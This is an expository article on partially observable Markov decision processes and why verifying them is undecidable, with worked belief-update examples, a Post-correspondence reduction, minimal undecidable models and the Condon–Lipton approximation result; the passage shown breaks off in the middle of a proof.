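# Undecidability of verification for partially observable Markov decision processes

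## What is a POMDP, and what does it mean to verify one?

A partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP) is a mathematical model of an agent that acts step by step in a partly random world whose true state it cannot see. Instead, the agent receives observations, which may be noisy or incomplete. The agent could be a robot that cannot tell one corridor from another, or a doctor treating a patient without a certain diagnosis. Verifying a POMDP means establishing, by calculation or proof, a claim about how it can behave, such as that some way of acting reaches the goal with probability above 0.9, or that no way of acting leads to a collision with probability above one in a million. For many claims of this kind, no general algorithm exists, and most of the others take a great deal of computation to check.

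The model comes from control theory and operations research. Åström (1965) introduced it in *Optimal Control of Markov Processes with Incomplete State Information I*, following a 1964 report of almost the same title for the IBM Nordic Laboratory. Smallwood and Sondik (1973), in *The Optimal Control of Partially Observable Markov Processes over a Finite Horizon*, gave an algorithm for the case where only a fixed number of decisions remain, and illustrated it with the maintenance of a machine whose internal condition the operator cannot see. Sondik (1978), in *The Optimal Control of Partially Observable Markov Processes over the Infinite Horizon*, treated processes that continue indefinitely, with later costs discounted. Artificial intelligence researchers adopted the model in the 1990s, through Cassandra, Kaelbling and Littman (1994), in *Acting Optimally in Partially Observable Stochastic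 Domains*, and above all through Kaelbling, Littman and Cassandra (1998), in *Planning and acting in partially observable stochastic domains*, whose definitions most later work follows.

### From visible to hidden states

The simpler model, in which the agent does see the state, is the Markov decision process (MDP). It has a finite set S of states, a finite set A of actions, and a transition function T, where T(s, a, s′) is the probability that the world moves to state s′ when the agent takes action a in state s. It often also has a reward function R, where R(s, a) is the number, possibly negative, that the agent receives for taking action a in state s. "Markov" means that the probability of each next state depends only on the present state and action, not on earlier ones.

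A policy is a rule for choosing actions. In an MDP, a policy that assigns one fixed action to each state is enough to maximise the chance of reaching a goal.

A POMDP adds a finite set of observations and an observation function to an MDP. After each action the world moves to some state s′, and the agent receives observation o with probability O(s′, a, o), without learning s′. Some papers instead draw the observation and the next state together from one joint distribution, and others attach a single fixed observation to each state. These differences are harmless, since a somewhat larger set of states can encode one convention in another.

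A policy for a POMDP (many papers say "strategy") chooses the next action from the history of actions and observations so far. It may choose at random, but Chatterjee, Chmelik and Tracol (2013) recall in *What is Decidable about Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes with ω-Regular Objectives* that deterministic policies are just as powerful here. Memory matters a great deal, because a robot that looks only at its latest observation does the same thing in every corridor that looks the same. A policy with a fixed, finite set of memory states is called a finite-state controller. The memory of a general policy can keep growing for as long as the run lasts.

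In the extreme case, a POMDP has only one observation, which carries no information. It is then called blind, and a policy for it is a sequence of actions. Automata theorists call a blind POMDP a "probabilistic automaton" and the sequence a word. Most of the impossibility proofs concern blind POMDPs. These are a special case, so a problem that no algorithm can solve for them cannot be solved by an algorithm for POMDPs in general either.

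### Beliefs

An agent need not store its whole history, because a probability distribution can stand in for it. The belief b assigns to each state s the probability b(s) that the world is in s, given everything the agent has done and observed. When the agent takes action a and observes o, Bayes' rule turns b into a new belief b′:

b′(s′) = O(s′, a, o) · Σₛ T(s, a, s′) b(s) / Pr(o | b, a)

The sum is the predicted probability of s′ after the action, before accounting for the observation. Multiplying by O(s′, a, o) then gives more weight to states that make the observation likely. The denominator is the overall probability of observing o, and dividing by it makes the new probabilities add up to 1.

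Kaelbling and colleagues give an example in which an agent stands in a row of four squares. The third is the goal, and the other three look identical. The agent can try to move east or west. It moves in the intended direction with probability 0.9 and in the opposite direction otherwise, and it stays where it is if a wall blocks the move. It starts on one of the three non-goal squares with equal probability. After it moves east and does not see the goal, its belief over squares one, two and four is 0.100, 0.450 and 0.450. After it moves east again and still does not see the goal, its belief is 0.100, 0.164 and 0.736. The agent has observed only that it is not at the goal, but it now assigns most of the probability to the easternmost square.

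The belief is a sufficient statistic, meaning that once the agent has computed it correctly, no further detail of the past improves its knowledge of the current state or its expected reward. Almost all of the theory relies on treating the beliefs themselves as the states of a new process, called the belief MDP. After action a, observation o occurs with probability Pr(o | b, a) and moves the process from belief b to the updated belief b′. The belief MDP is fully observable because the agent can always compute its own belief. Its reward for an action is the average of R(s, a) over the states, weighted by the belief. If the model is correct, the belief matches the true frequencies of the states, so the agent does not earn rewards for merely believing that things are going well, though Kaelbling and colleagues concede that it can look that way. If the transition or observation probabilities are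 wrong, everything computed from the beliefs is wrong too.

The drawback of this viewpoint is that the belief MDP usually has infinitely many states. Even with two hidden states, a belief is a number between 0 and 1, so the possible beliefs form a continuum.

A coarser summary stays finite. The belief support is the set of states to which the belief gives positive probability, so it records which states are possible and forgets how likely they are. A POMDP with n states has at most 2ⁿ − 1 supports. (Chatterjee and colleagues, like some other authors, use the word "belief" for this set, which can confuse a reader who moves between papers.)

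### The crossing example

A car approaches a pedestrian at the kerb. The pedestrian intends either to cross or to wait, with probability 1/2 each, and the intention never changes. The car has three actions. "Watch" gives a signal, "looks like crossing" or "looks like waiting", which is right with probability 0.85. "Yield" succeeds if the pedestrian means to cross, and "drive" succeeds if the pedestrian means to wait. Otherwise they fail, and both actions end the run. In variant A, the car can watch as often as it likes without penalty. In variant B, each watch ends the run in failure with probability 0.05, which represents the penalty for delay.

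In the Tiger problem of Kaelbling and colleagues, an agent faces two doors, one with a tiger behind it and the other with a large reward. Listening gives a reward of −1 and correctly indicates which door hides the tiger with probability 0.85. Opening the tiger's door gives −100, and opening the other door gives 10. In the original, the tiger moves to a random door after each opening and the game continues. In the episodic version, opening a door ends the game, which suits questions about reaching a goal, as *Approximating the Reachability Value of Posterior-Deterministic POMDPs* (Fijalkow, Ghosh and colleagues, 2026) points out. *Revelations* (2024) encodes a related problem with two final states, "dead" and "done". The original is still used as a test, for example in *Belief-State Engine* (2026), which runs language-model agents on it with the same listening probabilities, 0.85 and 0.15.

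Suppose the car watches once and the pedestrian looks like crossing. The belief in "cross" rises from 0.5 to

0.85 · 0.5 / (0.85 · 0.5 + 0.15 · 0.5) = 0.85.

After a second agreeing signal, the probability of the signalled intention is 0.85² / (0.85² + 0.15²) = 0.7225 / 0.745, or about 0.970, and after a third it is about 0.995. Each "crossing" signal multiplies the odds of "cross" by 0.85/0.15, a little under 6, and each "waiting" signal divides them by the same amount, so opposing signals cancel out. The belief therefore depends only on the lead, the number of signals by which one intention is ahead of the other.

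The lead can be any whole number, so even this tiny model has infinitely many reachable beliefs. But every signal could be wrong, so both intentions remain possible and the belief support never shrinks while the car is watching.

### Objectives

An objective determines which runs of the model count as good. The two most important objectives in verification are reachability and safety. A reachability objective specifies a set of target states, and a run is good if it ever enters one of them. A safety objective specifies a set of bad states, and a run is good if it never enters one. The model's reachability value and safety value are each the supremum, over all policies, of the probability that a run is good under that objective. The supremum is the smallest number that no policy's probability exceeds.

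In the crossing example, the target is success and the bad state is failure. Variant A shows that a policy can be optimal for safety and still never reach the target. A car that watches forever never fails, so it attains the safety value of 1, but its probability of success is 0.

The reachability value of variant A is also 1, but no single policy succeeds with probability exactly 1. If the car waits for a lead of 3 before acting, it succeeds with probability 0.995, and waiting for a lead of 10 raises that probability further. However, any policy that ever acts does so with some doubt left, and a policy that never acts cannot succeed. An objective is almost-sure if one policy achieves it with probability exactly 1, and limit-sure if policies can achieve it with probability arbitrarily close to 1. Success in variant A is therefore limit-sure but not almost-sure. Two other standard questions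 are whether some policy achieves the objective with positive probability, and whether the value lies above a given number such as 0.9, which is called the threshold problem.

Another family of objectives uses rewards. Suppose the agent collects rewards r₀, r₁, r₂, … step by step. The total reward is their sum, over a fixed number of steps or over the whole run. The discounted reward is r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …, where the discount factor γ lies strictly between 0 and 1, so distant rewards count for little. Kaelbling and colleagues note that its expected value equals the expected undiscounted reward in a world that stops with probability 1 − γ at every step. Variant B is similar, since each watch multiplies the car's prospects by 0.95. The average reward is the long-run mean per step, the limit of (r₀ + … + rₙ₋₁)/n as n grows. Each objective is evaluated by its expected value under the best policy.

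Two of these include reachability as a special case. If the agent earns 1 on first entering the target and nothing otherwise, the expected total reward is the probability of reaching the target. If the agent stays in the target forever once it enters and earns 1 at every step there, the expected average reward is also that probability. Questions about undiscounted rewards are therefore at least as hard as questions about reachability. These reductions fail under discounting, which greatly affects what an algorithm can compute.

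For systems that run without end, verification uses three more objectives:

- Büchi: the run visits the target states infinitely often, as when a robot must keep returning to its charger.
- coBüchi: the run leaves the states outside the target set for good from some moment on.
- Parity: every state carries a whole number, and the smallest number that occurs infinitely often must be even.

Parity objectives can express the other two, as well as reachability and safety. Chatterjee and colleagues call parity a canonical form because every property written in linear temporal logic, a standard language for specifying a system's behavior over time, translates into a parity objective.

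### Checking a policy, finding one, bounding them all

"Verifying a POMDP" can mean three different jobs.

The lightest is to check one given policy. The designer hands over the rule by which the car acts, and the verifier computes the probability that this rule succeeds. If the rule is a finite-state controller, then fixing it leaves an ordinary finite Markov chain with no choices in it, and the calculation is routine. Take the rule "watch until one intention leads by two signals, then act on it", in variant B. Look at the watches in pairs. The run survives both with probability 0.95² = 0.9025. The two signals are then both right with probability 0.7225, and they cancel out with probability 0.255, which puts the car back where it started. The success probability p therefore satisfies

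p = 0.9025 · (0.7225 + 0.255 p),

and so p is about 0.847. Similar calculations for other leads give the following table.

| Lead the car waits for | Success in variant A | Success in variant B |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (acts at once) | 0.500 | 0.500 |
| 1 | 0.850 | 0.808 |
| 2 | 0.970 | 0.847 |
| 3 | 0.995 | 0.804 |

The second job is to find a good policy. The table suggests waiting for a lead of two in variant B. Kaelbling and colleagues found the same rule for the original Tiger problem with discounted rewards, where the agent should listen until it has heard two more growls on one side than on the other. When they cut the reliability of listening from 0.85 to 0.65, the necessary lead rose to five. Any policy that a search finds gives a lower bound on the value. A known policy for variant B succeeds with probability 0.847, so the value of variant B is at least that.

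The table doesn't rule out a higher value, because it covers only four of infinitely many policies. The third job is to bound the probability of success under any policy, and here a short argument is enough. At a lead of two, the car succeeds with probability 0.970 if it acts now. If it watches again, it succeeds with probability at most 0.95, because the watch may end the run. So acting is best at a lead of two or more, and only a few beliefs are left to compare. At a lead of one, acting gives 0.85 and watching gives 0.892. At a lead of zero, acting gives 0.5 and watching gives 0.847. No policy beats 0.847, which is therefore the exact reachability value of variant B.

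The argument worked because watching carries a penalty that eventually outweighs any gain in certainty. Variant A has no penalty for watching, so the same argument does not work there.

Which of these jobs a verifier needs depends on whose choices the actions represent. Andriushchenko, Bork and colleagues (2024), in *Tools at the Frontiers of Quantitative Verification*, describe the open choices in such models as either controllable or adversarial. If the actions belong to a controller under design, one good policy is all the designer wants, and its success probability is the guarantee. If they belong to an attacker or an unpredictable environment, and the target is a disaster, the roles reverse. A policy that reaches the target is then an attack, and only a bound over all policies shows that the system is safe. (The attacker in a POMDP is half-blind too, since its choices depend on the same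 limited observations.)

In a 2023 comparison by Andriushchenko and colleagues, the tool PAYNT searches directly for finite-state controllers, so its results bound the best achievable probability from one side only. The model checkers PRISM and Storm also simplify the space of beliefs to get a bound from the other side. If both bounds are sound, the true value lies between them, but in general the gap is not guaranteed to close. Andriushchenko and colleagues described tool support for such advanced models as "in its infancy".

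### Decidable, semi-decidable, undecidable

A yes-or-no question that can be asked of infinitely many inputs is decidable if some algorithm answers it correctly for every input in finite time, and undecidable otherwise. Some undecidable questions are still semi-decidable, meaning that some algorithm confirms every "yes" in finite time but may run forever when the answer is "no". The standard example is whether a computer program ever halts. If the program halts, running it will eventually show this, but if it is still running after a year, it may yet halt later.

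For fully observable models, reachability is decidable. Linear programming can compute the reachability value of an MDP in polynomial time, meaning that the number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the model's size. The linear program has a variable x(s) for every state s, with x(s) = 1 on the target states. For every other state s and every action a, x(s) must be at least Σ T(s, a, s′) x(s′), summed over s′. No variable may be negative, and the program minimises the sum of all the variables. In the solution, x(s) is the highest probability of reaching a target state from s.

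The threshold problem for reachability in POMDPs is semi-decidable. Suppose some policy reaches the target with probability above 0.9. Every run that reaches the target does so after finitely many steps, so for some number n the policy exceeds 0.9 within its first n steps. There are finitely many deterministic plans of n steps, and an algorithm can evaluate each in finite time. It can therefore try all plans of one step, then all plans of two, and so on, and stop at the first that exceeds 0.9. If no policy exceeds 0.9, the algorithm never stops, because the failure of all plans up to one length doesn't rule out that a longer plan would succeed.

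If a second procedure could confirm every "no", running it alongside the search would decide the threshold problem. No such procedure exists for POMDPs in general, because the threshold problem is undecidable, even for blind POMDPs. Individual POMDPs can still be easy to settle. For variant B with the threshold 0.9, the search above runs forever, but the argument about the penalty for watching shows in a few lines that the answer is "no".

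## Why can no algorithm decide whether a probability exceeds a threshold?

The proof that the threshold problem is undecidable is a reduction from a puzzle about strings that no algorithm can solve in general. It translates each instance of the puzzle into a blind POMDP in which some policy exceeds the threshold if and only if that instance has a solution. An algorithm for the threshold problem would therefore also solve the puzzle, so no such algorithm can exist. The construction needs only binary fractions, coin flips and the parabola x(1 − x).

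### Post's correspondence problem

The logician Emil Post published the puzzle in 1946. An instance is a finite list of pairs of words made of 0s and 1s, which one can picture as dominoes with a top word and a bottom word. The player lays dominoes side by side, using each kind as often as needed and at least one in all. The player wins if the top words joined together spell the same string as the bottom words joined together. This instance has three dominoes:

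| Domino | Top word | Bottom word |
|---|---|---|
| a | 1 | 101 |
| b | 10 | 00 |
| c | 011 | 11 |

A solution must begin with a, because the two words on b start with different symbols, as do those on c. After a, the top string is 1 and the bottom string is 101, so the next top word must begin with 01, and only c has such a word. The strings are now 1011 and 10111. Adding b and then c gives 1·011·10·011 = 101110011 on top and 101·11·00·11 = 101110011 below, so the sequence acbc solves the puzzle.

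A computer can find a solution whenever one exists by trying all sequences of one domino, then all sequences of two, and so on. But no algorithm can always recognise that there is no solution, because dominoes can simulate a computer program. The words on the dominoes can be chosen so that the bottom string is always one step of the program's computation ahead of the top string. To match the bottom string, the top string must copy the program's latest configuration (the contents of its memory and its place in the code), but every domino that copies a piece of this configuration also adds a piece of the next one to the bottom. A few other dominoes let the top string catch up, but only once the program has halted. The puzzle therefore has a solution exactly when the program halts, and no algorithm can decide that for all programs.

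### Turning a string into a probability

The next ingredient is a three-state automaton whose probability of accepting a string of 0s and 1s is the binary fraction with those digits. Its states are "undecided", "accepted" and "rejected", and it never leaves the last two. For each symbol, an undecided automaton flips a fair coin. On heads it accepts if the symbol is 1 and rejects if it is 0. On tails it stays undecided and goes on to the next symbol. The first symbol therefore determines the outcome with probability 1/2, the second with probability 1/4, and so on. The automaton accepts the string 101 with probability 1/2 + 1/8 = 0.625, which is 0.101 in binary. *Undecidability Results for Probabilistic Automata* (Fijalkow, 2017) uses this machine as a simpler version of one from Michael Rabin's 1963 paper, which introduced probabilistic automata.

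A single action can process a whole word. In the automaton for the top words, action c stands for 011, so an undecided run that takes c accepts with probability 3/8, rejects with probability 1/2, and stays undecided with probability 1/8. After the sequence acbc, this automaton accepts with probability 371/512, which is the binary fraction 0.101110011. An automaton built in the same way for the bottom words accepts with the same probability after acbc. After a alone, the top automaton accepts with probability 0.5 and the bottom one with probability 0.625.

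### Scoring a match

Let u(w) and v(w) be the acceptance probabilities of the top and bottom automata after a sequence of actions w. The reduction combines the two machines by means of a hidden coin. When the agent takes its first action, a fair coin selects one of the automata, and the whole sequence then runs in that one. The run counts as a success if it ends in the top automaton and that has accepted, or if it ends in the bottom automaton and that has *not* accepted. The probability of success is

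A(w) = ½ u(w) + ½ (1 − v(w)) = ½ + ½ (u(w) − v(w)),

which equals 1/2 exactly when u(w) = v(w). The solution acbc scores 1/2, and the sequence a scores 0.25 + 0.1875 = 0.4375.

The construction requires a blind agent, which has to use the same sequence for both automata and so forces a comparison of the two strings. An agent that could see which automaton the coin had selected would choose a different sequence for each, and the result would not show whether the strings match.

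Adding a "stop" action to the model makes A(w) a reachability probability. Stopping moves the run to the target state if its current state counts as a success, and to a permanent dead end otherwise. A deterministic policy for a blind POMDP is a sequence of actions. If w is the word before the first "stop", the policy reaches the target with probability A(w). A policy that never stops never reaches the target. A randomised policy's probability of reaching the target is an average of these probabilities, so it can exceed a threshold only if A(w) does for some word w.

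Two gaps remain. The first is that the empty word matches itself, but the hidden coin is tossed only at the first ordinary action, so an agent that stops at once lands in the dead end. The second is that different strings can give the same number. The sequence acb spells 101110 on top and 1011100 below, which are equal as binary fractions because zeros at the end add nothing, so acb scores 1/2 without solving the puzzle. *Probabilistic Finite Automaton Emptiness is Undecidable* (Rote, 2024) closes this gap by writing a 1 after every symbol, so that 0 becomes 01 and 1 becomes 11. Every string now ends in 1, so different strings give different numbers. With these padded words, acbc still scores 1/2, a scores 0.4453, and acb falls short of 1/2 by 2⁻¹⁵, about 0.00003.

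So no algorithm can decide whether some word scores exactly 1/2. This does not yet prove that the threshold problem is undecidable, because a word that does not solve the puzzle may score above or below 1/2.

### From equality to a threshold

For any number x,

x(1 − x) = ¼ − (x − ½)²,

so x(1 − x) equals 1/4 at x = 1/2 and is smaller everywhere else. To exploit this, run two independent copies of the whole construction on the same actions, and count a success only if the first copy succeeds and the second fails. The new score is B(w) = A(w)(1 − A(w)). The solution acbc gets exactly 1/4. The sequence a gets about 0.246 with the original words and 0.247 with the padded ones. With padded words, acb misses 1/4 by 2⁻³⁰, less than one part in a billion. Some word scores at least 1/4 if and only if the puzzle has a solution, so no algorithm can decide whether some policy reaches the target with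 probability *at least* 1/4.

The threshold problem is whether a probability is strictly *above* a given number. Fijalkow argues in one sentence that if the questions "equal to" and "at least" are both undecidable, then "above" must be too. Rote points out that this does not follow. For example, the score B never exceeds 1/4, so it is trivial to decide whether some word scores above 1/4.

A valid step was already in the literature by 1969. It adds a bonus to the score that is positive but too small to lift a wrong word over the threshold. Let L be the length of the longest padded word on any domino. After n actions, u(w) and v(w) are both whole multiples of 2⁻ᴸⁿ, so if they differ at all, they differ by at least that much. A word that does not solve the puzzle therefore misses 1/4 by at least ¼ · 4⁻ᴸⁿ. Now change the opening of the model. With probability 1/2 the run enters the machinery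 for B, with probability 1/8 it enters a bonus state, and with probability 3/8 it goes to the dead end. The bonus state counts as a success, but at every action, including the first, a run survives there only with probability 4⁻ᴸ. The final score is

C(w) = ½ B(w) + ⅛ · 4⁻ᴸⁿ.

If w solves the puzzle, C(w) is 1/8 plus the bonus, so it exceeds 1/8. If w does not solve it, the first term falls short of 1/8 by at least the bonus, so C(w) is at most 1/8. The puzzle therefore has a solution if and only if some policy reaches the target with probability above 1/8, which completes the proof.

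The construction can be adapted to thresholds other than 1/8. For a threshold of 0.9, the first action leads to certain success with probability 31/35 and otherwise starts the original construction, because 31/35 + (4/35) · ⅛ = 0.9. Making the first action lead to certain failure with some probability lowers the threshold in the same way. Rote states the theorem for every fixed threshold strictly between 0 and 1.

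In the example, L is 6, so the probability for acbc exceeds 1/8 by 2⁻⁵¹, about 4 · 10⁻¹⁶. A numerical tool that works to six decimal places would report 0.125000 for both this solution and the near miss acb. Anne Condon and Richard Lipton proved in 1989, by a different method, that the problem remains undecidable even when a rough answer is enough, so these small margins are not the only obstacle.

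In some instances, the reachability value equals the threshold exactly. Blondel and Canterini (2003), in *Undecidable Problems for Probabilistic Automata of Fixed Dimension*, give an example, which they credit to J. Karhumäki, that in binary form has the two dominoes (001, 0) and (00, 100). The first domino adds two 0s to the top string and one to the bottom, while the second adds two to each, so a solution could not use the first domino. The second alone fails at the first symbol, so the puzzle has no solution. Yet there is an endless sequence of dominoes that starts with the first one and keeps the two strings in agreement for as far as both extend. Longer and longer initial segments of this sequence give words whose scores C(w) come arbitrarily close to 1/8. The reachability value of the resulting POMDP is therefore exactly 1/8, which no policy attains, and 1/8 is the smallest bound that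 holds for every policy.

### Who proved it, and for which models

Papers on POMDPs usually credit the theorem to Azaria Paz's 1971 book *Introduction to Probabilistic Automata*. Rote traced the first proof to a 1969 paper by Masakazu Nasu and Namio Honda, which Paz condensed in his book and acknowledged in his bibliographical notes. Nasu and Honda's proof includes the bonus trick, and they credit its key ideas to three Japanese colleagues.

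Alberto Bertoni is also often cited, for a 1974 conference paper. He did build an automaton with the score A(w), but according to Rote he used it for a different question, whether the scores of all words stay at least some fixed distance away from 1/2. The version with x(1 − x) comes from Gimbert and Oualhadj (2010), in *Probabilistic Automata on Finite Words*. They also found that an algorithm can decide the threshold problem if only one transition of the automaton is random, but that the problem is already undecidable with two random transitions.

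For decades this result about automata had little contact with artificial intelligence, until Madani, Hanks and Condon brought it into that field with *On the Undecidability of Probabilistic Planning* (1999). In their planning problem, actions have random effects, and the question is whether any plan succeeds with probability above a threshold. A plan is a string of actions and its success probability is the string's acceptance probability, so the automata theorem carries over. They extended the result to POMDPs that run for an unlimited time, with total or average rewards. The previous section's translation of reachability into rewards is enough to prove this for the undiscounted versions. Their abstract also lists discounted rewards and the avoidance of bad states, though for these the undecidability of the exact threshold leaves more room for approximation. Condon and Lipton had only sketched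 their proof in 1989, and the 2003 journal article by Madani, Hanks and Condon gave it in detail.

The same construction works almost unchanged for systems that run forever. Once a run enters the target or the dead end, it stays there, so reaching the target, visiting it infinitely often and eventually staying in it forever all have the same probability. This probability also equals the expected long-run share of time spent in the target. Chatterjee, Henzinger and Tracol (2011), in *The Decidability Frontier for Probabilistic Automata on Infinite Words*, use this observation to extend the undecidability of threshold questions from reachability to Büchi, coBüchi and average-reward objectives.

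By the theorem, no program can take any POMDP and always either return a policy with success probability above 90% or correctly report that none exists. A program could still do this for many POMDPs, or accept every POMDP but sometimes answer "don't know".

### How small can an undecidable model be?

The reduction produces an action for every domino and many states, but the threshold problem is undecidable even for small models. Blondel and Canterini proved this for automata with two actions and 46 states.

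Their method represents each domino as a six-by-six table of weights, so that multiplying the tables of several dominoes yields the table of the combined strings. To use only two actions, they place the tables for k dominoes side by side, as k blocks of six states. One action applies the current block's table, and the other moves the run to the next block, returning to the first after the last. Playing the fifth domino therefore takes four moves, one application of the table, and then more moves until the run is back at the first block. Four more states adjust the threshold and convert the weights into probabilities, for a total of 6k + 4. In 2003, seven was the smallest number of dominoes for which the Post correspondence problem was known to be undecidable, so the construction needed 46 states.

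The same paper considers isolated thresholds, which are thresholds that the acceptance probabilities of words do not come arbitrarily close to. Whether a given threshold is isolated is undecidable for automata with two actions and 420 states, and whether an automaton has any isolated threshold is undecidable for two actions and 2,354 states. As a corollary, no algorithm can decide whether all products formed from two given 47 × 47 matrices with non-negative rational entries stay below some fixed bound, a question that arises when engineers study the stability of systems that switch between modes.

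Turlough Neary showed in 2015 that the Post correspondence problem is undecidable with five dominoes, which alone reduces the automaton from 46 states to 34. The problem is decidable with two dominoes and remains open for three and four. Rote (2024), in *Probabilistic Finite Automaton Emptiness is Undecidable for a Fixed Automaton*, reduced the sizes further by improving the constructions, and compared them with earlier ones by Volker Claus and Mika Hirvensalo.

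| Result | States | Actions | What varies between instances | Threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claus, 1981 | 9 | 9 | transition probabilities | 1/9 |
| Blondel and Canterini, 2003 | 46 | 2 | transition probabilities | 1/46 |
| Hirvensalo, 2007 | 25 | 2 | transition probabilities | 1/25 |
| Rote, 2024 | 7 | 4 | transition probabilities and starting distribution | 1/7 |
| Rote, 2024 | 18 | 2 | transition probabilities and starting distribution | 1/18 |
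| Rote, 2024 | 7 | 6 | starting distribution only | 1/7 |
| Rote, 2024 | 28 | 2 | starting distribution only | 1/28 |

These figures count the states of an automaton. The corresponding POMDP needs a "stop" action, a target and a dead end in addition.

The most striking rows are those in which only the starting distribution varies. The model in these rows is fixed, with seven states, six actions and known transition probabilities. An instance supplies only the agent's initial belief, a list of seven probabilities. No algorithm can decide, for every such belief, whether some sequence of actions succeeds with probability above 1/7. Rote remarks that the result "is not deep", since it follows readily from known ideas. The dominoes can encode a universal computer, a fixed machine that can run any program, and only the first domino depends on the program. Applying that domino in advance turns it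 into the starting distribution.

Such models are artificial, and nobody has shown that POMDPs from robotics or medicine tend to encode computations of this kind. But the results show that limiting the number of states and actions is not enough by itself to make verification possible. It is also unclear how few states are enough to make the problem undecidable. In 2003 Blondel and Canterini did not know whether an algorithm exists for automata with two states.

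### Why no proof system can be complete

A "yes" to the threshold problem can be certified by a finite plan that exceeds the threshold, but as the previous section explained, no procedure can confirm every "no". It follows that no sound proof system can prove every true claim of the form "no policy for this POMDP exceeds this threshold". A proof system here is a computer program that takes a claim and a finite text, always finishes, and returns "valid" or "invalid". It is sound if it never returns "valid" for a false claim. If a sound system had a valid proof of every true claim of this form, one could decide the threshold problem by searching in parallel through all finite plans for one that exceeds the threshold and through all finite texts for a valid proof that none does, since exactly one search would succeed. This limit applies to ordinary set theory, in which mathematicians can formalise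 nearly all of their work, as long as it is sound. It also applies to the seven-state model with fixed transitions, where for any sound proof system, some starting belief has a true bound that the system cannot prove.

For any sound proof system, one can construct a true bound that the system cannot prove. Let P be a program that uses the reduction to build a POMDP from its own code, searches all finite texts for a valid proof in the system that no policy exceeds the threshold in that POMDP, and halts if it finds one. (Programs that refer to their own code are a standard construction in the theory of computation.) If such a proof existed, P would halt, the corresponding puzzle would have a solution, and some policy would exceed the threshold, so the system would have proved a falsehood. Since the system is sound, no such proof exists, so P runs forever and the bound is true. Adding this bound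 as an axiom gives another sound proof system, which has a true bound of its own that it cannot prove.

Every software tool that computes sound upper bounds counts as a proof system here, because another program can check the record of its calculation. For some POMDPs and some true bounds, such a tool must run forever, stop without an answer, or return a weaker bound than the true one. More computing power does not remove these cases. The theorem still allows proofs about particular models, like the one for variant B of the crossing example.

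The certificates for "yes" can also be extremely long. No computable function of a POMDP's size bounds the length of the shortest plan above the threshold, when one exists. If there were such a bound, an algorithm could decide the problem by checking every plan up to that length, which is impossible because the problem is undecidable.

In *Power of Randomization in Automata on Infinite Strings*, Chadha, Sistla and Viswanathan (2011) studied whether some infinite sequence of actions gives a blind model a positive probability of visiting its target states infinitely often. They showed that this question is one level above the threshold problem in the arithmetical hierarchy, which ranks undecidable problems by how many alternations of "there is" and "for all" are needed to state them. So no algorithm can confirm every "yes" answer in finite time, and none can confirm every "no".

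## Why does accepting an approximate answer not help?

The proof in the previous section depends on margins as small as 2⁻⁵¹, which are too small to matter in practice, but the problem remains undecidable with much larger margins. No algorithm can estimate the reachability value of every POMDP to within 0.1. Fijalkow derives this result, along with most of the other well-known impossibility results for blind POMDPs, from a single theorem. It states that no algorithm can take any blind POMDP and answer "yes" if its reachability value is 1 and "no" if the value is at most 1/2. This holds even if the algorithm may answer anything or run forever on models with values in between.

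Any other number strictly between 0 and 1 could take the place of 1/2. If an algorithm could estimate every reachability value with an error of at most 0.49, it would give models with value 1 an estimate of at least 0.51 and models with value at most 0.01 an estimate of at most 0.50. It could then separate the two kinds of model, which is impossible. No algorithm can guarantee a maximum error smaller than 0.5, the error guaranteed by answering 0.5 for every model.

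### A question about two matrices

Lipton (2009), in *The Unbounded Power Of Randomness*, recalls that the result began with a question from Anne Condon. Suppose two tables of transition probabilities can be applied to a starting distribution in any order, any number of times, and either some order brings the probability of a chosen state above 2/3 or every order keeps it below 1/3. Condon asked whether an algorithm can tell which is the case. Lipton first guessed that one could, but after reading a 1981 paper by Rūsiņš Freivalds on finite automata that flip coins and can reread their input, he saw a way to prove the opposite. Lipton (1989), in *Recursively Enumerable Languages Have Finite State Interactive Proofs*, announced the result in a technical report, and the joint conference paper followed that year. Condon and Lipton (2005), in *On the Complexity of Space Bounded Interactive Proofs*,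 gave the full proof.

They studied interactive proofs, in which a prover tries to convince a verifier that has very little memory. In a blind POMDP, the agent corresponds to the prover, its actions to the prover's messages, and the hidden states to the verifier.

The agent has to prove that a certain program halts. The program runs on a two-counter machine, which has finitely many lines of code and only two variables, called counters, both non-negative integers. At each step the machine tests which counters are zero, adds or subtracts 1 as the code requires, and moves to another line. Marvin Minsky showed in 1961 that such machines can carry out any computation, so no algorithm can decide whether a given one halts.

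The agent's actions spell out a claimed run of the machine. For every step, the agent writes as many 0s as the first counter holds, as many 1s as the second holds, and the current line of code. With finitely many states, the POMDP can check that both counters start at zero, that the lines follow each other as the code requires, and that the last line is the halting one. But finitely many states cannot store a number of unlimited size, so the POMDP flips coins to check that the counters change correctly between steps, for example from 1,000,000 to 1,000,001.

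### The game of "double" against "sum"

Suppose the automaton has to find out whether i = j in a string of i letters a followed by j letters b. In the version Rote describes, two sides compete, each with two fair coins.

- "Double" flips its first coin twice for every a and its second coin twice for every b, so the coins get 2i and 2j flips.
- "Sum" flips each of its coins once for every letter, so both get i + j flips.

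A coin is lucky if it comes up heads every time. The automaton needs to remember only whether each coin has shown tails yet and the remainder of i − j on division by 12. If this remainder is not zero, the counts differ and the result is "different". Otherwise the result is "different" if only Double has a lucky coin, "same" if only Sum has one, and "undecided" in all other cases.

If i = j, each of the four coins is flipped 2i times, so the two sides are equally likely to win. For example, with three a's and three b's, each coin is lucky with probability 1/64, and "same" and "different" each come up with probability 0.030.

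If i and j differ but leave the same remainder, they are at least 12 apart, so twice the smaller number is at least 12 less than i + j. One of Double's coins therefore gets at least 12 fewer flips than each of Sum's. Each flip fewer doubles a coin's chance of being lucky, so Double's coin is at least 2¹² times as likely to be lucky as each of Sum's. Since Sum has two coins, "different" is at least 2¹¹ = 2,048 times as likely as "same". For three a's and fifteen b's, Double's first coin gets 6 flips and is lucky with probability 1/64, while Sum's coins get 18 each. The result is "different" with probability 0.016 and "same" with probability 0.0000075.

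Freivalds used a simpler race, in which one coin is flipped for each a and one for each b, and the side with fewer letters wins far more often. This works when an automaton rereads the same string. In a POMDP, though, the agent has to write the string again each time, and Lipton points out that it could write fewer a's in one copy and fewer b's in the next. Both sides would then win about equally often, as if the counts matched. Double has the advantage whichever letter is rarer, so alternating in this way doesn't help the agent.

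### Checking a whole run

The POMDP runs one such game for each counter at every step of the claimed run. Each game compares the counter's new value with its old one, after allowing for the 1 that the code adds or subtracts. Only a few games overlap at any moment, so finitely many states are enough. The run gets the verdict "correct" if every game ends in "same" and "incorrect" if every game ends in "different". Otherwise there is no verdict.

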